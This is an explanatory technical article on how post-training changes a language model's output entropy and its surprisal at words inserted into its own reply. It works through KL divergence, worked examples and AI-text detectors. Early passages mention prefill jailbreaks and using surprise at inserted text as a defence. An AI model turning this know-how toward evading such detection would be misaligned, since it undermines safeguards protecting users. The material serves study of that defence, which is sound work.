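# How post-training changes a language model's output entropy and its surprise at text it did not write

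## Entropy, surprisal and the stages of post-training

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of documents, mostly from the web, to produce a base model. They then train it on less material to answer questions and follow instructions. This second phase is called post-training. In a conversation, a post-trained chat assistant takes in its own earlier replies along with the rest of the text, and anyone who controls that text can replace those replies with other words. The model assigns probabilities to the replacement words too. How improbable are they compared with words the model would have produced itself, and how does post-training change the difference?

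A model's surprise at text it did not write has some practical importance, because researchers and attackers both write words into models' replies. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, suggest that a model whose probabilities change in response to such words could help defend against jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety training) that supply the start of the answer. The same change makes testing harder, because a model continuing a scripted reply may behave differently than when it writes the whole reply itself.

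### How a chat model comes to read its own replies

Models work on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. To generate text, the software runs the model on the sequence so far, draws one token according to the probabilities the model outputs, appends it and repeats. A setting called temperature adjusts the draw. At 1, the software uses the probabilities unchanged, and below 1 it shifts them towards the likelier tokens.

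When a language model processes a passage that a person wrote, it computes a probability distribution over the next token at every position, even if no token is sampled. A researcher can then look up the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Every likelihood measurement of inserted text depends on this.

A conversation reaches the model in the same form as any other text. Hugging Face's guide *Getting Started with Chat Templates for Text LLMs* describes a chat as a list of messages, each with a role such as "user" or "assistant". A chat template turns the list into one sequence, with special markers where turns begin and end. An example in Hugging Face's *Chat templates* contains a user's greeting, the assistant's reply, the user's next question, and a marker that opens a new assistant turn for the model to write. The earlier reply is now part of the input. The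 model processes it again (or reuses stored results from processing it before, which is equivalent), and nothing in the sequence records who actually wrote it.

A developer can therefore write part of the assistant's turn by hand. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes "prefilling", in which the model continues from text already in the final assistant message. In its example, a user asks for an answer in JSON, a data format, and the developer supplies the opening bracket and first field name so that the model keeps to the format. *Own text* is text in the context that was generated by the same model that is reading it; papers call it on-policy text. *Inserted text* is text in the assistant's turn that the model did not generate; papers call it off-policy text or, at the start of a reply, a prefill. The label depends on which model is reading, so a paragraph that Qwen wrote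 is own text for Qwen but inserted text when placed in Llama's turn.

### Surprisal, entropy and KL divergence

The *surprisal* of a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, −ln p, measured in nats. In Barolo's example, a model has read "The study found that" and gives 8% to "participants" and 3% to "students" as the next token. The surprisal is 2.53 nats if "participants" follows and 3.51 nats if "students" does. A token given a probability of 100% would have a surprisal of zero.

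The surprisals of successive tokens add because their probabilities multiply. *Hey, guess what* (2026), a study of what people and models infer from remarks about the ordinary and the unusual, scores a continuation by the sum of its tokens' surprisals. The sum works there because the study compares the same continuation in different contexts. Comparing texts of different lengths requires the mean surprisal per token. Some papers report perplexity, which is *e* raised to that mean, so a mean of 0.69 nats is a perplexity of 2.

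Surprisal concerns the token that appeared. *Output entropy* concerns the whole distribution before anything appears, and is the average surprisal the model expects at the next position:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

If four tokens are equally likely and the rest impossible, the entropy H is 1.39 nats. If one of the four has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, H is 0.17 nats. The likely token then has a surprisal of 0.03 nats, and each of the others has 4.61. A token's *excess surprise* is its surprisal minus the entropy, which is −0.14 nats for the likely token and +4.44 for each of the others. On text the model samples itself at temperature 1, excess surprise averages out to zero, because each token is drawn with the probability the model assigns it.

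*KL divergence* compares two distributions. It is the extra surprisal one pays, on average, for predicting text from distribution P with the probabilities of distribution Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) ln [P(v)/Q(v)].

Suppose a human writer picks each of two words half the time, and a model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. The model's mean surprisal at the writer's choices is 1.20 nats, of which 0.69 is the writer's own entropy and 0.51 is the KL divergence. If the words are instead sampled from the model and scored with the writer's probabilities, the KL divergence is 0.37. This asymmetry matters for the effects of different kinds of training.

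Two further quantities compare two texts under the same model. The *surprisal gap* is the mean surprisal of inserted text minus that of the model's own text, and its size depends on both entropy and KL divergence. The *reading-entropy gap* is the model's mean output entropy while reading another source's text minus its mean output entropy while reading its own.

### Who writes the text at each stage

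Post-training usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). The developer collects prompts together with answers worth imitating, and adjusts the model's parameters to lower the surprisal of the answers. SFT uses different text but, as Barolo notes, the same loss as the first phase of training.

In the best-known early case, InstructGPT, people wrote that text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained the model on their written answers to some 13,000 prompts, going through the data 16 times. The paper reports that the model was already overfitting after the first pass, meaning that its loss on held-out human answers rose. OpenAI kept training because later versions did better with human raters. So even when people wrote all the demonstrations, more SFT made new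 human answers less probable than they had been after one pass. That is somewhat surprising if SFT on human text simply teaches a model to write as varied people do.

Much recent SFT data is partly or mostly synthetic. Barolo describes modern datasets of millions of examples that mix human and synthetic text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, used roughly 2.3 million examples for the reasoning model in that fully open family, with answers mostly from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Changes in a model's probabilities after training on such data are weak evidence about the effect of human demonstrations.

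*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) commonly comes next. It trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Training raises the log probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). In the paper's outline, the SFT model writes both answers and people choose between them. Rafailov and colleagues add that in practice one would like to reuse public collections of pairs, which other models may have written. For Olmo 3's reasoning model, a large Qwen3 model wrote the preferred answers and a far smaller one wrote the rejected answers. In all these cases the pairs exist before training starts, and the model generates nothing while it trains.

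*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains the model on text it writes itself, using prompts and checks that the developer supplies. In the procedure that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under this name, the model samples answers to a prompt and a program checks each one, for example against the known solution of a mathematics problem. Correct answers receive a fixed reward and incorrect ones get none. Training then makes the rewarded answers more probable. RLVR grew out of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT, in which contractors ranked the model's outputs, a second network learned to predict their rankings, and that network's score served as the reward. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty at every token for moving away from the SFT model. The average of this penalty is a KL divergence.

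Post-training usually follows the order SFT, DPO, RLVR, but some models depart from it. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares open models before and after post-training, follows OLMo 2 through that sequence. Apertus 1.5, however, goes through reinforcement learning before DPO, and one branch of Olmo 3 applies reinforcement learning to the base model with no SFT. The developers of these models released checkpoints (saved copies of the parameters) after each stage. Without them, nobody outside the laboratories could tell at which stage a distribution narrowed. Even with them, any drop in entropy measured during DPO occurs in a model that a particular SFT dataset has already shaped.

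### Two meanings of "on-policy"

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the system that selects actions. Here the policy is the language model and its actions are tokens. *On-policy training* uses samples that the model has just produced, as in RLVR, while *off-policy training* uses a fixed set of texts, as SFT and DPO normally do. In papers, "on-policy text" in a context refers to the model's own text, whether or not any training is taking place.

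Asvin G. and Lindsey report that a model trained only by SFT and DPO, which they class as off-policy methods, already has lower output entropy on its own replies than on other models' replies. A model can thus respond differently to on-policy text without any on-policy training. To keep the two meanings of "on-policy" separate, the term is used below only for training data, and text in the context is called either "own" or "inserted".

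### Four things to measure

Discussions of whether a model "recognizes" text it did not write often confuse four measurements, including surprisal and output entropy. The surprisal of a text measures how improbable its tokens are under the model. Output entropy during reading measures how spread out the model's predictions are at each position, whatever token follows. It can be low even on text the model did not write, because the model also makes confident predictions on passages it has memorized from its training data. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports both the surprisal of human dialogue and the model's surprisal on its own output. Both numbers are needed to tell whether human text is unusual for the model or the model is uncertain about everything.

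*Sampled diversity* is measured by generating several answers to the same prompt and comparing them. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) draw 16 answers to each prompt. They measure variety in wording by counting distinct runs of words, and variety in meaning by comparing numerical representations of whole answers. Post-trained Olmo 3 models wrote stories with more varied wording than the base model's but less varied content. A model can therefore remain quite uncertain about the next word and still tell much the same story each time. The answers were sampled at temperature 0.6, which narrows the choice of tokens in addition to any effect of training.

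Researchers can also measure detection, by asking the model whether someone else wrote part of its reply and counting the correct verdicts. High surprisal makes inserted text easy to find for an outside program that can see the probabilities, but the model's answer in words may not draw on the same information. In one case, it apparently did not. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that the signal that changed Llama-3.1-70B's verdict lay outside the internal directions they had linked to surprise and entropy.

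### The common account

A widespread view is that SFT on human text keeps a model's distributions broad, while reinforcement learning and preference optimization narrow them, and that this narrowing makes inserted text stand out.

Kang and colleagues point out that minimizing average surprisal on a body of human text is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. That divergence becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something people do write, so the training pushes the model to cover the whole range of human text. Training on a reward has no such effect, because a model can earn the maximum reward on a prompt by always giving the same top-scoring answer. Rafailov and colleagues explain the KL penalty in RLHF partly as a guard against collapse onto single high-reward answers. Large falls in output entropy during training are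 common enough to have a name, *entropy collapse*.

The evidence on which stage reduces diversity is mixed. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier papers that attribute the loss to DPO in storytelling, to the reward step in creative tasks and to SFT in reasoning. They found that the reasoning branch of Olmo 3 lost by far the most diversity at SFT. This counts against any general claim that SFT is harmless, but hardly against the claim about human text, because models wrote the answers used in that branch's SFT.

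The last step of the account, that narrower distributions make insertions more conspicuous, needs its own evidence, because narrowing can raise or lower the surprisal of an inserted word. Suppose that a base model opens a reply with "Certainly" 30% of the time and with "Well" 5% of the time, and that post-training narrows the distribution by moving these figures to 90% and 0.1%. An inserted "Well" becomes much easier to spot, because its surprisal rises from 3.0 to 6.9 nats, but an inserted "Certainly" becomes harder to spot, because its surprisal falls from 1.2 to 0.1 nats.

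## What the size of the surprisal gap depends on

The earlier examples, "Certainly" and "Well", were single words. Over a whole text, the surprisal gap is the difference between two averages, and a few lines of algebra split it into parts that training can change separately.

Let p be the model's distribution over the next token and q the distribution of whoever, or whatever, wrote the inserted text. The model's own text comes from p, so its mean surprisal is −Σ p(v) ln p(v), which is the output entropy H(p). The inserted text comes from q, but the model still scores it with p, so its mean surprisal is −Σ q(v) ln p(v). Replacing ln p(v) with ln q(v) − ln [q(v)/p(v)] turns this into two familiar sums:

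−Σ q(v) ln p(v) = −Σ q(v) ln q(v) + Σ q(v) ln [q(v)/p(v)] = H(q) + KL(q‖p).

Subtracting the mean surprisal of own text gives

gap = H(q) + KL(q‖p) − H(p).

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, use the same split to explain how image models score pictures unlike their training data (out-of-distribution, or OOD, data). The algebra is standard, but they argue that people forget the entropy of the incoming data because it is constant during training, so it doesn't affect the optimization.

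H(q) is the unpredictability that would remain for a reader who knew exactly how the source writes, so training the reading model doesn't change it. KL(q‖p) is the extra surprisal that arises when the model's predictions differ from the source's distribution, and it is never negative. H(p) is subtracted. In a text of many tokens, each term becomes an average over positions. The first two terms average over contexts that the source wrote, while H(p) averages over contexts that the model wrote, a difference that complicates the analysis below.

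If the first two terms stay fixed, every nat of lost output entropy adds a nat to the gap, but often they change too. If a developer trains a model on one author with a narrow style until p matches q, output entropy may fall a lot, but the KL divergence falls to zero and the gap is zero. H(q) can also be lower from the start, as when the inserted text comes from another chat model that post-training narrowed in a similar way. So even if we know that post-training halved a model's output entropy, we can infer little about its surprisal on inserted text without knowing the text's source.

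### A worked example

Suppose the same four continuations are possible at every position, and the source and the untuned model both give them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Both entropies are 1.28 nats, and the KL divergence and the surprisal gap are both zero.

Cubing each probability and dividing by the sum of the cubes sharpens the model's distribution to 0.64, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01. This is equivalent to sampling the untuned model at a temperature of one third, and is only a crude stand-in for post-training. The mean surprisal of the model's own text falls from 1.28 to 0.89 nats per token. The source's distribution is unchanged, but the mean surprisal of its text under the model rises from 1.28 to 1.54 nats. The gap is therefore 0.65 nats, of which 0.39 comes from the model's own text becoming more predictable and 0.26 from the source's text becoming less so. A developer who tracked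 only output entropy during training would miss the 0.26-nat increase.

The increase in surprisal on the source's text is very uneven. The most likely continuation becomes less surprising, falling from 0.92 to 0.45 nats, while the least likely one rises from 2.30 to 4.61 nats. The least likely continuation accounts for a tenth of the source's tokens and about 30% of their total surprisal.

Other sources fare differently under the same sharpened model:

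| Source's probabilities | H(q) | KL(q‖p) | H(p) | Gap | Gap before sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.28 | 0.26 | 0.89 | +0.65 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.89 | −0.02 | −0.22 |
| always the likeliest | 0 | 0.45 | 0.89 | −0.44 | −0.36 |

The source in the second row is about as narrow as the sharpened model and has nearly the same preferences, so its text is slightly less surprising than the model's own. The source in the third row always takes the most likely continuation. Its text has half the surprisal of the model's own, even though its KL divergence from the model is larger than the first source's. Sharpening pushed its gap further below zero because the surprisal of the most likely continuation fell by 0.47 nats, while that of the model's own text fell by only 0.39.

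Surprisal cannot fall below zero, so the gap cannot fall below −H(p), but it has no upper limit. If a model's output entropy is 0.1 nats, inserted text can be at most 0.1 nats per token more predictable to the model than its own text.

### Text that is too predictable

Reversed gaps first attracted attention in image models. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem start from a finding by Nalisnick and colleagues that models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to pictures of the kind they had trained on. The house numbers, which are the simpler set, scored higher whichever of the two sets a model was trained on, as one would expect if entropy were responsible. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) comes closer to testing this explanation. Adding noise to the foreign samples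 raises their entropy, and likelihood-based detection went from poor at very small amounts of noise to almost perfect once the noise passed a small threshold. This result fits the entropy explanation, but noise may well raise the KL divergence too, so the experiment does not isolate the entropy term.

Language models do the same with text they have memorized. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, ran Llama 3.1 8B over an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland*. The model's output entropy averaged 0.11 bits (0.08 nats) per token, and the surprisal of Carroll's words was several calculated standard deviations lower. They call such text "over-typical", and text that is more surprising than the model's entropy predicts "under-typical". Llama would be unlikely to reproduce the excerpt by sampling, since even a 99% chance of the right token at every step gives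 it only a 37% chance of getting 100 tokens in a row right.

For the same reason, a text made by choosing the most likely continuation at every step is a poor imitation of a sampled text. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) makes the general point that the set of texts one would expect to sample often excludes the most likely text. In the worked example, the sharpened model would write the most likely continuation 25 times in a row about once in 70,000 attempts. The mean surprisal of that passage is three standard deviations below the average for the model's own passages of the same length.

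Low surprisal therefore does not prove that the model wrote a text. A detector that accepts everything below some threshold will accept Carroll along with Llama, and this applies to one of Mudireddy and colleagues' own proposals, which sets only an upper limit. A sound test needs a lower limit as well. (They do suggest a use for the low side: if a long excerpt from a human-written book is over-typical, the book was almost certainly in the training data.)

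A negative gap can also arise with ordinary prose that no model has memorized. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested base models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, stories and programming solutions. The models' entropy over their own generations was well above their mean surprisal on the human text, so the gap was negative, and the difference grew as the generations got longer, up to the limit of 1,024 tokens. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already found the same drift in GPT-2 and in an older kind of network. Base models therefore violate the general claim by Basani and Chen (2025), in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, that a model's own text is on average no more surprising to it than human text is. The identity does not guarantee that claim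 either.

The mismatch of contexts matters here because a base model can predict human prose quite accurately and still drift, when generating, into text it finds harder to predict. Cao and colleagues attribute this drift to accumulated error. The model occasionally samples a rare token, and its next predictions are less certain because it has seen few passages like the one it is now continuing. Bigger models were hardly better at this on prose. A base model may therefore start with a negative gap, and narrowing its output distribution would first bring the gap back towards zero. In the same study, instruction tuning lowered entropy and raised surprisal on human text, and in the largest models entropy ended up too low.

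### Length and spread

An average gap is little help in judging a single short passage. The usual measure of how well a score separates two kinds of text is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen inserted passage has a higher mean surprisal than a randomly chosen passage of the model's own text, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

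With one token from the first source and one from the sharpened model, the AUROC is only 0.65. Longer passages are easier to tell apart because their average surprisal varies less. The surprisal of a single token has a standard deviation of 0.72 nats in the model's own text and 1.28 in the source's. If tokens are independent, the standard deviation of the mean over N tokens shrinks by a factor of √N, so the gap of 0.65 nats equals 0.44√N standard deviations of the difference between two passages' averages. If those averages are also normally distributed, the AUROC is about 0.84 at 5 tokens and 0.99 at 25. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem give a more conservative bound that assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions. It guarantees an AUROC of at least 0.80 at 25 tokens but gives no guarantee at 5.

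The second source in the table has a gap of −0.02 nats, which is so small relative to the spread that reaching 0.84 would take over 3,000 tokens by the same calculation. Because the gap is negative, the inserted passages are the less surprising ones.

In real text, each token depends on those before it. A writer who turns to an obscure subject raises the surprisal of a whole run of words, and an unfamiliar name has a surprisal of many nats the first time and very few the next. Basani and Chen's detector uses this pattern as evidence, measuring how surprisal changes from one token to the next and whether bursts of unpredictability cluster. They also used GPT-2 to score 200 human essays and 200 essays by GPT-4-Turbo, and the human essays varied more, both from essay to essay and from token to token within an essay. Where surprising tokens cluster, 25 tokens carry less information than 25 independent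 draws, so the figures of 0.84 and 0.99 are too high for real text of those lengths.

A few tokens can also account for much of a text's average surprisal. In *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (2026), Amin, Lu and Yin added eight random identifiers, such as codes and made-up measurements, to news articles of about 200 words. By their estimate, those eight strings accounted for about half of each article's total surprisal under Llama-3.1-8B. A measured gap may therefore reflect a few names and numbers more than style.

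### Excess surprise

Surprisal depends on the kind of text as well as on who wrote it. A list of surnames has high surprisal even when the model itself sampled it, while standard legal wording pasted in by a lawyer has low surprisal. Excess surprise corrects for this by comparing each token's surprisal with the expected surprisal under the model's distribution at that position.

When a model scores text it sampled itself at temperature 1, the expected excess is zero at every position, whatever came earlier. Probability theorists call a series with this property a martingale difference sequence, and *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) points out that a family of detection scores has it. Even if the last ten tokens were unusually surprising for their positions, the expected excess of the next is still zero. The excesses therefore average out as they would if they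 were independent, however strongly the tokens depend on one another. *AdaDetectGPT* (2025) sets its detection threshold using the central limit theorem for such sequences.

Mudireddy and colleagues prove that the mean excess of a long text approaches zero when the model scoring it also generated it. In their experiments, the mean excess of GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B on their own text stayed within two predicted standard deviations of zero. For Llama, a *Harper's Magazine* article and a passage from OpenAI's o1 Pro both had a mean excess several standard deviations above zero. The experiments restricted each prediction to roughly the 100 most likely tokens, in both sampling and scoring, so they do not test the full distribution.

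Because own text has a mean excess of zero, the surprisal gap also splits in a second way:

surprisal gap = mean excess surprise on inserted text + reading-entropy gap.

In the worked example, every context leads to the same distribution, so the reading-entropy gap is zero and the excess is the whole surprisal gap. In real text, either term can make up most of the surprisal gap, so two experiments with the same gap may differ greatly in how much each term contributes.

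All this assumes sampling at temperature 1. A lower temperature favours likely tokens, so the mean excess falls below zero. If the untuned model in the example samples at a temperature of one third, its text has a mean surprisal of 1.06 nats against an entropy of 1.28, an excess of −0.22. The sharpened model writes the same text at temperature 1 but has an excess of zero, because the probabilities used to score it have narrowed too. A negative excess on own text therefore indicates narrow sampling but does not show whether training has narrowed the model. Experimenters who sample at 0.6 or 0.7 and score at 1 also get own text with less surprisal than H(p), so they measure a larger gap than the identity gives.

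Low temperatures also have a slower effect. Asvin G. and Lindsey let the base version of Llama-3.1-70B continue web text, and found that at low temperatures its output entropy declined along the passage as unsurprising tokens filled the context. At temperature 1 it stayed roughly flat. This doesn't quite match the rise that Cao and colleagues measured, though 20 continuations per temperature could easily miss a gradual change that shows up in 5,000. Asvin G. and Lindsey also express excess surprise as a fraction of the entropy, (S − H)/H, where S is the token's surprisal. This ratio becomes very large for unlikely tokens when the model is confident. In the distribution with one continuation at 97% and three at 1%, it is about 26 for each of the 1% tokens.

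The best-known detector built on this quantity is Fast-DetectGPT, which Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, designed to tell machine-written passages from human ones. When the same model does the sampling and the scoring, its statistic is

d = (ln p(x) − μ) / σ,

where ln p(x) is the passage's log probability, μ is the log probability the model would expect from tokens drawn at the same positions, and σ is the standard deviation of that quantity. Since μ is minus the sum of the entropies, the numerator is the total excess surprise with its sign reversed. Dividing by σ puts passages of different lengths and spreads on one scale. In tests on news, encyclopedia passages and stories from five older models, with each model scoring its own text, mean log probability alone had an average AUROC of 0.87 and entropy alone 0.50, no better than guessing. The combined statistic reached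 0.99. In further tests on stories from ChatGPT and GPT-4, scored by other models, accuracy rose steadily with the length of the passage.

Bao and colleagues report values around 3 for machine text and around 0 for human text. The machine value does not fit the theory neatly, because text sampled at temperature 1 from a model's full distribution should average 0 when that model scores it. A value of 3 means that the machine passages were more predictable than such sampling would make them. Sampling only from the likelier tokens would have that effect. The human value is less puzzling, since a model that predicts human prose well has an average surprisal on it close to its entropy. A threshold tuned on base models may therefore fail on post-trained ones, where the model's own text still averages 0 at temperature 1 but human text may have moved well below 0.

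### Why likelihood does not establish authorship

Checking for text that is too predictable as well as too surprising detects Carroll and the most likely continuation, but misses the source with a gap of −0.02, whose mean excess is also −0.02. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem object to typicality tests in general on these grounds, since a foreign source's entropy and KL divergence can both differ from those of the model's own text and still add up to the same total.

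Methods that compare two models have an advantage because the entropy of the text's source, H(q), cancels. They score the text with the suspected author's model p and a second model R, then take the difference in average log probability. The result is KL(q‖R) − KL(q‖p), which shows which model is closer to the source. This works well when one of the two models wrote the text. When the sharpened model is compared with the untuned one, the difference on the sharpened model's own text is 0.18 nats per token in its favour. On text from a third party that always picks the most likely continuation, the difference is 0.47, so by this measure that text looks more like the sharpened model's work than the model's own text does.

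The score also depends on what else is in the context. Amin and colleagues studied a measure of human contribution, defined as the share of a text's surprisal that the person's prompt removes. They kept each article fixed, identifiers included, and changed only whether the scoring model's prompt contained those identifiers. Including them raised the score by 32 to 51 points out of 100 on average, depending on the model, and raised it for all 2,100 pairs of model and news article. Articles that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote with the identifiers in its instructions averaged 85% human when scored with the full prompt and 15% when scored with only the visible request. Context can affect inserted text in the same way. A sentence that would stand out in the assistant's turn becomes easy to predict if the user's message has already quoted it, and the model's own sentence can look foreign if someone later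 removes the instructions that prompted it.

Even a better scoring method cannot always distinguish a reply the model wrote in the assistant's turn from one a user pasted there. Amin and colleagues show that when one transcript is compatible with two histories, one in which the person contributed some amount and one in which the person contributed nothing, any estimate of the contribution based on the transcript alone must be wrong by at least half that amount in one of them. Assistant turns can be ambiguous in the same way. If a user samples a reply from the model and pastes it into the assistant's turn under the same prompt, the tokens and every probability computed from them are identical to those of a reply the model wrote there.

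## What each training objective does to entropy and to the gap

The surprisal gap is H(q) + KL(q‖p) − H(p). Training can change the last two terms, and the effect depends on what the method optimizes. SFT lowers the surprisal of chosen texts, reinforcement learning raises an average score, and DPO widens the difference between two log probabilities.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The SFT loss is the model's mean surprisal at the demonstrations. If the demonstrations come from a source with distribution q and the model's distribution is p, the expected loss is H(q) + KL(q‖p). Training can reduce only the KL term, because H(q) is fixed. At the minimum, p equals q, so the model's output entropy equals the source's and the gap is zero. SFT closes the gap for whichever source wrote the demonstrations, whether contractors or DeepSeek. It can also raise output entropy if the model starts with lower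 entropy than the source.

A broad source produces a broad model because leaving out something people write raises the mean surprisal more than including things they don't. Suppose people write a certain continuation 10% of the time. It adds 0.23 nats to the mean surprisal if the model also gives it 10%, but 0.69 nats if the model gives it 0.1%. If a model puts a tenth of its probability on things nobody writes and is otherwise accurate, its mean surprisal is only 0.11 nats higher than a fully accurate model's.

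Human demonstrations vary partly because many people write them. If one contractor always opens with "Sure" and another always opens with "Yes", each is perfectly predictable, but a model with no information about who is writing has to give each word a probability of 50%, which is an entropy of 0.69 nats. This source of entropy shrinks once the opening words reveal the writer, so a model trained on pooled human answers may have considerably higher entropy at the start of a reply than further in.

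All this assumes enough demonstrations to represent q. With one answer per prompt, a model can bring the training loss to zero by memorizing the answers. The source in the earlier worked example picks among four continuations with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If it supplies one answer, and training continues until the model gives that answer 97% probability and the other three 1% each, output entropy is 0.17 nats. A second answer from the same source matches the first only 30% of the time, so its mean surprisal is 3.23 nats, against 1.28 for a model that had learned the source's real distribution. The gap is about 3.1 nats, even though the text comes from the source used in training. The effect is milder in real models, which share parameters across prompts and so learn general habits as well as particular answers. InstructGPT's loss on held-out human answers rose after the first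 of 16 passes, probably because of this effect.

SFT on a single teacher model follows the same theory, with the teacher's distribution as q. A student that matches its teacher exactly also has the same gap as the teacher on text from every other source, including humans. If the developer samples the teacher at a low temperature, the student learns the sharpened distribution and reproduces it at temperature 1. In the worked example, a teacher with an entropy of 1.28 nats, sampled at a temperature of one third, would produce a student with an entropy of 0.89 nats. A student can therefore acquire the narrow output distribution that reinforcement learning gave its teacher without any reinforcement learning of its own.

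### Reward with a KL penalty

For RLHF with a KL penalty, let π(y) be the probability a model gives to a whole answer y, π_ref(y) the probability under the reference model (usually the SFT model), r(y) the answer's reward and β the strength of the penalty. Training maximizes the objective

E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

Now define a distribution π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting it into the objective gives β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term is a constant, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO from this same formula. Taking negative logarithms of both sides shows what happens to the surprisal of any answer, whoever wrote it:

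change in surprisal = ln Z − r(y)/β.

Answers with a reward above β ln Z become less surprising, and those below it become more surprising. This threshold is higher than the average reward of the reference model's answers (unless all rewards are equal), so an answer with average reward becomes more surprising. Averaged over the reference model's text, surprise rises by KL(π_ref‖π*), which is never negative.

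Suppose that correct answers earn 1 and incorrect ones 0, the reference model is right 20% of the time, and β is 0.5. Then the threshold is 0.41, and the tuned model is right 65% of the time. Surprisal falls by 1.18 nats for every correct answer and rises by 0.82 nats for every incorrect one, for an average rise of 0.42 nats over the reference model's text. These are totals for whole answers, so in a 200-token answer, a rise of 0.82 nats averages only 0.004 nats per token, which would be very hard to notice.

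With a weak penalty (β = 0.01), incorrect answers become 98 nats more surprising, but correct ones become only 1.6 nats less surprising, because their combined probability cannot exceed 100%. The decrease is the same for every correct answer, whether a person wrote it or the model would have, so the optimum doesn't narrow the choice among them. The common account is therefore wrong about the direction of the change for correct solutions written by people, at least at the optimum.

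The effect on the gap is clearer once ln Z cancels. In nats per answer, the gap under π* is the sum of two differences:

- the mean surprisal of the inserted text under the reference model, minus that of the tuned model's own text under the reference model;
- the mean reward of the tuned model's own text minus that of the inserted text, divided by β.

Training on a reward widens the gap between the model's surprise at inserted text and its entropy to the extent that the text scores worse than what the model now writes. Correctness checks don't score competent human solutions lower, but a learned reward model might if it was trained on ratings from people who liked the format and tone of assistant replies. If human answers score one point lower than the tuned model's and β is 0.05, the reward term adds 20 nats per answer to the gap, or 0.1 nats per token over 200 tokens.

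Entropy can rise or fall. As 1/β rises from zero and the reward begins to take effect, the entropy over whole answers changes at a rate of −Cov(ln π_ref, r). It falls if likely answers get higher rewards and rises if rare answers do. Suppose a reference model gives 90% probability to a wrong answer and 10% to the right one, for an entropy of 0.33 nats. With β at 0.455, the optimum gives each answer 50% and the entropy is 0.69 nats. With β at 0.1, nearly all the probability is on the right answer and the entropy is close to zero. Rewarding rare answers can therefore raise entropy at first, then lower it as β decreases.

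### Policy-gradient updates and covariance

In practice, training moves in small steps, and many RLVR runs have no KL penalty. Without that penalty, the objective does not favour variety among correct answers, so the updates determine how much variety remains.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a popular algorithm for RLVR. It samples several answers to a prompt, scores them, subtracts the group's mean score from each score, and usually divides by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*. The update raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in answers with a negative advantage.

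Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trace the loss of entropy to the covariance between a token's log probability and its advantage A. For a small step of size η,

change in entropy ≈ −η Cov(ln π, A).

This is the same covariance as in the KL-penalty case, but it now applies at each step. Entropy falls when an update rewards a likely token or penalizes an unlikely one, and rises when it does the reverse. Cui and colleagues report that the covariance stayed mostly positive during training. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) offers a plausible reason: a good base model already tends to give correct answers higher probabilities than incorrect ones.

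The border between "likely" and "unlikely" tokens depends on the distribution. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that raising one token's raw score lowers entropy if the token's probability exceeds e^−H, where H is the current entropy, and raises entropy otherwise. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the border is at 0.28. A full gradient step also changes the other tokens' scores, which moves the border up enough in this example that rewarding the 0.3 token slightly raises entropy. The paper also shows that these effects average out to zero over tokens sampled from the model. To first order, then, training on the model's own samples does not by itself lower entropy. For entropy to fall, the reward has to be correlated with probability, or something else in the algorithm has to favour likely tokens.

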